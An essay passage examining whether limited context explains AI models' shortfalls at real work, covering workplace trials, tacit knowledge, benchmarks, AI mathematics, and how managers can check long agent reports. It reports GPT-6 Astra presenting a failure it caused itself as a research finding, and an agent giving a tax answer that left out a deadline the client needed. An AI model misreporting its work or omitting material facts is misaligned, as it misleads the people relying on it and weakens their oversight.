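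Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a fuller version in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee five minutes after arriving, who hasn't read the company's documents or messages or seen its code. Such an employee is not much use at first but is quite useful after a month, and he thought very long contexts might let a company train a model for a job in a similar way. He also pictured automated AI researchers that have read every paper in their field, keep a whole codebase in view while they write millions of lines, and spend the equivalent of decades checking each line. A company would need to train only one and could then copy it.

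This version of the argument is more persuasive because it doesn't need models to become cleverer, only to have the information a colleague learns in the first month. But it also relies on models' speed, wide reading and ability to be copied, which have little to do with context length.

The argument also depends on how context combines with other abilities. Suppose the weakest of three abilities limits the quality of the work:

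quality = min(context, judgment, reliability)

Suppose work is only as good as the weakest of three abilities, which include context and reliability. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, an engineer scores 9 for context and 8 for each of the other two, while a model scores 4 for context, 6 for reliability and 7 for the third. The engineer's work then rates 8 and the model's 4. Raising the model's context to 10 improves its work only to 6, its reliability score, so the engineer still leads. Real abilities can partly make up for each other, so this rule is too strict, but longer context would reverse the order only if the model's other abilities were already good enough or improved too.

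### Whether missing context explains the failures

Some of the best evidence that context matters comes from a trial by METR. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for about five years, and randomly chose which tasks they could do with AI tools. The tools made them 19% slower, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The projects averaged more than a million lines, or over 10 million tokens, about 50 times the context window of that year's Claude models. Some of the programmers said the tools lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. But they also rejected more than half of the code the tools suggested, so the tools' unreliability may have slowed them just as much.

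*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), contrasts this trial with three others, covering 4,867 developers, in which AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26% and junior developers gained most. That fits the idea that AI helps least where people know a project well, though less skilled programmers also have more to gain from any help. The tools have improved so much since early 2025 that neither result is a good guide to the size of the effect today.

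Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work several times in 2026. In February, Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to hand over three of his tasks, and the models failed all three (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch AI, 2026). In a larger trial in October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee (*We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer and older models reached the employee standard on any task. But Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, so the gap was closing.

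The table lists the main failures from these trials, with a judgment in each case on whether missing context was the cause.

| Failure | Was missing context the cause? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of its test runs gave no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing | No. It had set the limit itself |
| Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart after seeing many examples of Epoch's style | Probably not. The examples were in its input |
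| Models reused existing ideas in research tasks | Probably not. More reading would also supply more ideas to reuse |
| Models relied on their first attempts | No |
| Models struggled to pick out the key findings | Partly. They had the data, but may not have known what Epoch's readers would find new |
| Models preferred their own output to better human work | No. They had both to compare |
| Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a stilted article with many errors | Partly. It didn't know Ho's preferences, but its data analysis and graphs were also poor |

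Most of these are failures of judgment about material the model already had. A defender of the argument could reply that finished charts are only a small part of what an Epoch designer knows. The designer has also seen rejected drafts and heard why colleagues rejected them. A model with a record of every draft and comment might do better.

Ho's February test offers a little evidence on this. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on its article over two rounds. Some problems went away, but new ones appeared, and he concluded that it would be easier to start again. The test doesn't settle the question, because an employee receives far more than forty comments in a year and Opus 4.5 is several generations old. Ho thought a model could fairly easily learn his preferences and Epoch's outlook. He expected something else to become the limit, and his own work to shift toward things that are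 "hard to stuff into AI contexts".

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Much of what people know about a workplace falls into that category. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave an example in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). One group of programmers had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second group, which wanted to extend it, received the complete code, thorough documentation and personal advice from the first. The second group still proposed additions several times that would have spoiled the design, and the first group saw at once that the existing structure allowed a simpler solution. Naur concluded that the people who build a program understand why each part is as it is and how it could change. He called this understanding a theory of the program and argued that no documentation fully conveys it.

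Knowledge also goes unrecorded for more ordinary reasons. Writing things down takes time, and the person who does it is rarely the one who benefits. Long-standing employees no longer notice what a newcomer would find strange. Some knowledge is awkward to record, such as which manager approves requests without reading them or which customer's complaints the team can safely ignore. Other knowledge is skill, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi described in 1966 by saying that we can know more than we can tell. For example, an engineer may sense that a change is risky before being able to say why.

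Recording meetings, messages and screens would capture much of this. If someone mentions in a meeting that the warehouse computers can't run a new library, a model could find the remark months later. New employees would benefit too, so having worked there for years would be less of an advantage. But the record would only sometimes include people's reasons for what they said and did. People also choose their words more carefully when they know they're being recorded, and would probably move the most sensitive conversations elsewhere.

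If 50 employees each read and produced 40,000 tokens a day, the record would reach 500 million tokens in 250 working days. Even without duplicates, such as copies of a message sent to ten people, it would be far larger than a flagship model's context window, so software would have to select which parts to give the model.

AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis, gives an idea of how models cope with such records. Its projects would take several weeks, and each is built from thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 did best, but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. That figure is partly a result of strict marking, since one omission fails a task, but strict marking can't explain why no model met even half of the criteria on 31 of the 91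 tasks. The information was all written down, and the models still had trouble finding it, putting it together or judging what mattered.

### Other human advantages

Margondai and colleagues found that AI systems had passed expert level on many well-defined tasks, often within one or two years of scoring far below it. They also listed areas where people kept a clear advantage. Most of the evidence for that advantage comes from 2023 to 2025. They warned that some of it might soon be out of date, and some already is.

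| Human advantage | Evidence in the review | Later results | Overtaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability on long tasks | People scored twice as high as AI with 32 hours for a research task | Models complete week-long software tasks about half the time | On much software work |
| Novel problems | AI scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 | 95.8% in November 2026 | Yes, on this kind of test |
| Learning from little data | Children hear or read under 100 million words by age 13, and models need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many | Nothing comparable | No |
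| Knowing when they are wrong | Models sounded confident whether or not they were right | Models still overrated their own work in Epoch's trial | Apparently not |
| Physical work | Robots completed 12% of household tasks | Nothing comparable | No |

The change is most striking on novel problems. ARC-AGI-2 consists of small visual puzzles, each with a few examples of an unfamiliar rule. People succeeded in 62% of recorded attempts. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its harder successor, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player in an unfamiliar game without explaining the rules. Latent Space reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Such scores depend partly on the software around the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard one. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 79% for Fable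 5.2 on the standard set-up.

The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles fit easily into the context windows of 2023, so lack of context didn't cause models' earlier failures, and longer context can't be the main reason they now succeed. The puzzles require learning from a few examples, so models have improved at this within a task, even though their training still takes far more text than a child ever encounters. Continual learning from one job to the next remains unsolved.

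Progress on long tasks is more uneven. METR's work-week figure comes from software tasks designed to be self-contained. The Remote Labor Index covers paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate on the index rose from 2.5% at its release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. That is fast progress, but Fable 5 still failed more than four in five projects. Freelancers usually start without inside knowledge of the client's company, so missing context is unlikely to explain most of these failures.

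The remaining gaps have also become harder to describe. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. In Mollick's experience, it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or made-up facts. Epoch's list of failures fits that description, since a chart can be cluttered even when all its numbers are correct.

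### Mathematics without longer windows

Models took the lead in mathematics in 2026 without longer context windows, at least in their public versions. Developers haven't published the window lengths of some unreleased models that found proofs. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) mentions proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous statement about the distribution of prime numbers, and of other problems of similar stature. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture in quantum computing by the third day of a run.

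Mathematics suits models for reasons that don't apply to most workplaces. A famous problem often takes only a few lines to state. Most of the relevant knowledge is in published papers, so much of it is already in the model's weights, and no colleague holds an unwritten fact needed to solve the problem. Software can also check proofs, so developers can reward correct ones in training and a system can discard its failed attempts.

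Some of these proofs are very long, however. According to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, the written version of OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a central theory of particle physics, is mathematically well defined runs to 1,147 pages. At 500 words a page that is about 765,000 tokens, and formulas would add more, so the text would nearly fill a flagship model's context window. This looks like the sort of large, connected work that people expected to require longer windows.

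A proof is easier to divide than a codebase. Mathematicians break it into lemmas, smaller results that they prove separately. Once they have proved a lemma, the rest of the argument needs only its statement, which can stand in for the full proof. Programmers try to do the same by dividing a program into parts with clear descriptions, but the descriptions are rarely complete. A function described as "calculates the refund" may also write to a log that another team uses for its accounts. Compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary, is therefore riskier for code than for proofs, and a longer window is more useful.

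The mathematical results show that better reasoning and long, checkable effort can move models ahead of people in a demanding field. They are evidence against limited context being the main reason models trail people, but they don't rule out that context matters in a large codebase.

Patel changed his forecast after watching AI's progress in fields where software can check the answers and thinking about what it implied for AI research. By 2025 he had become skeptical that models could improve on the job as people do, and earlier in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away and might be only months away. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030,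 "but plausibly as early as next year".

AI research is partly like mathematics, because experiments often produce a score. But someone has to choose the experiment and notice when the score is misleading. In Epoch's October trial, GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery despite having plenty of numerical results. Patel's forecast depends on models soon getting much better at this kind of judgment, which may happen, since they are improving quickly at almost everything else. Patel also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic studying how much AI has sped up the company's progress. Linford reports that evaluators found the pace had doubled.

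The automated researcher Aschenbrenner pictured has come much closer, but the context window that holds millions of lines of code has not. Three million lines would take about 30 million tokens, 30 times a flagship window. In the argument, longer context leads to better AI researchers. If Patel is right, better AI researchers might come first and find ways to give models longer context or lasting memory.

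### Who directs whom

Greater ability doesn't automatically bring authority. Hospital directors know less surgery than their surgeons, and company directors have rarely read the code their companies sell. They are in charge because an owner, a board or the law gave them that authority, and they answer for the results.

An AI can be given authority in the same way, without knowing more than its staff. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, put a version of Claude in charge of a San Francisco shop with human employees. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), which retells a report in *Time*, says Claude fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Claude was slow to act because the employee handbook had disappeared from its working memory. A longer or better-managed context would have helped with that, but Claude's authority came from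 Andon Labs' decision to put it in charge.

A subtler change is that people can keep the formal authority but make decisions largely within limits set by an AI agent. A person needs more than 52 hours to read a million tokens of English, so a manager whose agent has worked through that much material has to rely on its summary. The agent then decides which problems to mention, how many options to offer and which one to recommend.

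Managers have always relied on summaries from their staff, of course. They can ask a second employee, look at the original documents or remember who has misled them before. These methods work with agents too, up to a point. Suppose 2% of the statements in an agent's report are false, and the manager checks *k* of them at random against the sources. The chance of finding at least one false statement is

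chance = 1 − 0.98^*k*

or 33% for 20 statements and 95% for 150. If the manager has time for 20, most reports with errors will pass.

Checking statements also can't reveal what the report leaves out. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, tested agents on tax work in *DAYJOB* (2026). In one example, a client called Anna had moved out of her apartment in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. The agent said that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. Everything it told her on that point was true, but it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which she needed to know in case the sale was delayed. More context would hardly have helped the agent, because the deadline follows from the date she moved out and a standard rule.

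### Checking work that is too long to read

Few experiments have directly tested how well people can judge work based on material they haven't read. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had a model summarize sections of a book, then summarize those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, people could judge a summary by reading only the shorter texts it was based on. Other people who had read the books then rated the final summaries. The best model's summaries were as good as an average human-written one only about 5% of the time, and often read like lists of events. Today's models would do far better, but every step can still look acceptable while the final summary misses the point of the book.

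Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with debate. People had to choose between two answers to a question about a story they couldn't see, while two models that had the story argued for opposite answers and quoted from the text. People chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. A company could similarly have one agent attack another's report. But in the experiment one of the two answers was always right, and the debaters knew what question to argue about, whereas Anna didn't know to ask about a deadline. Margondai and colleagues also note that the benefit of debate shrinks or disappears when the judge has the same information as the debaters, though managers usually have less information than the agents, as the judges did in Khan's experiment.

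Even when people can see everything, they often trust AI too much. In a mammography study cited in the review, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experienced radiologists were misled less, but they were still misled. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI assessed résumés less carefully, and chose worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. As agents improve, managers may therefore check less and miss more of the errors that remain. Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the work and counting how many the checkers find, so that a company at least knows whether its checking works.

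In mathematics, people can check a proof without reading all of it. The program Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so people mainly have to confirm that the statement and its definitions mean what they should, which is far less to read. Linford reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof while the 1,147-page written version remained unreleased. Software tests provide a partial check for programs, covering only the cases somebody thought to test, and there is no comparable check for a business plan or a legal strategy.

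Even perfect checking would not settle what to work on. Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, and wants them to decide what they want to happen. People could keep choosing the questions long after AI became better at answering them. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes a worse future, which Litt stresses is not a prediction, in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and the number of results explodes, but progress stalls. To set the direction as Braverman wants, people would need to understand enough of the results to know which questions are worth asking next.

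### Whether delegation weakens attention

Eliav hypothesizes that people may gradually lose the ability to take in long material because they delegate so much to AI. In what Eliav calls the Delegation Feedback Loop, people hand over easier and easier tasks as AI improves, such as a two-sentence reply declining a meeting. They then get less practice, their abilities decline, and they delegate still more.

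Office workers' screen visits got shorter in Mark's records, but delegation to language models wasn't the cause, because the records end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. The records therefore can't be used to test the effect of such delegation.

Some evidence supports the separate steps. In a survey of 319 office workers cited in the review, those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, but a survey can't establish which caused which. A small study of brain activity found that most people who had written an essay with a language model couldn't quote accurately from it minutes later, though other researchers have since published criticism of the study's analysis. In a third study, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterward. However, the patients before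 and after differed, and related measures did not fall significantly.

An experiment with Turkish high-school students had seemed to provide stronger evidence until it was reanalyzed. Bastani and colleagues reported that students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did much better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it. The researchers had assigned whole classes to each method, so students in the same class don't count as independent cases. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) corrects for this. After the correction, the data no longer support the claim of a lower exam score, though they don't rule it out.

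Evidence from older technologies suggests the opposite. Reviews covering more than 130 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. Among more than 400,000 older adults, those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, although this may be because healthier people use more of it. Language models could still have a different effect, because they can take over thinking as well as arithmetic.

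Even if every step in Eliav's loop is real, the decline need not continue without limit. Suppose each unit of extra delegation reduces skill by *b*, and each unit of lost skill leads to *a* more units of delegation. An initial increase *D* then grows to

*D* · (1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + …) = *D* / (1 − *ab*)

as long as *ab* is less than 1. If *ab* is 0.2, the loop adds only 25% to the original increase and then stops. It runs away only if *ab* is 1 or more, and nobody has measured either number.

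There is better evidence for a narrower concern, that relying on AI could weaken the skills managers need to question an agent's summary. Studies of airline pilots found that automation left their manual flying largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, work out what had gone wrong and decide what to do next. Those skills are close to the ones managers need. A company could help its managers keep them by having them do some of the work without AI from time to time, as airlines do with manual flying.
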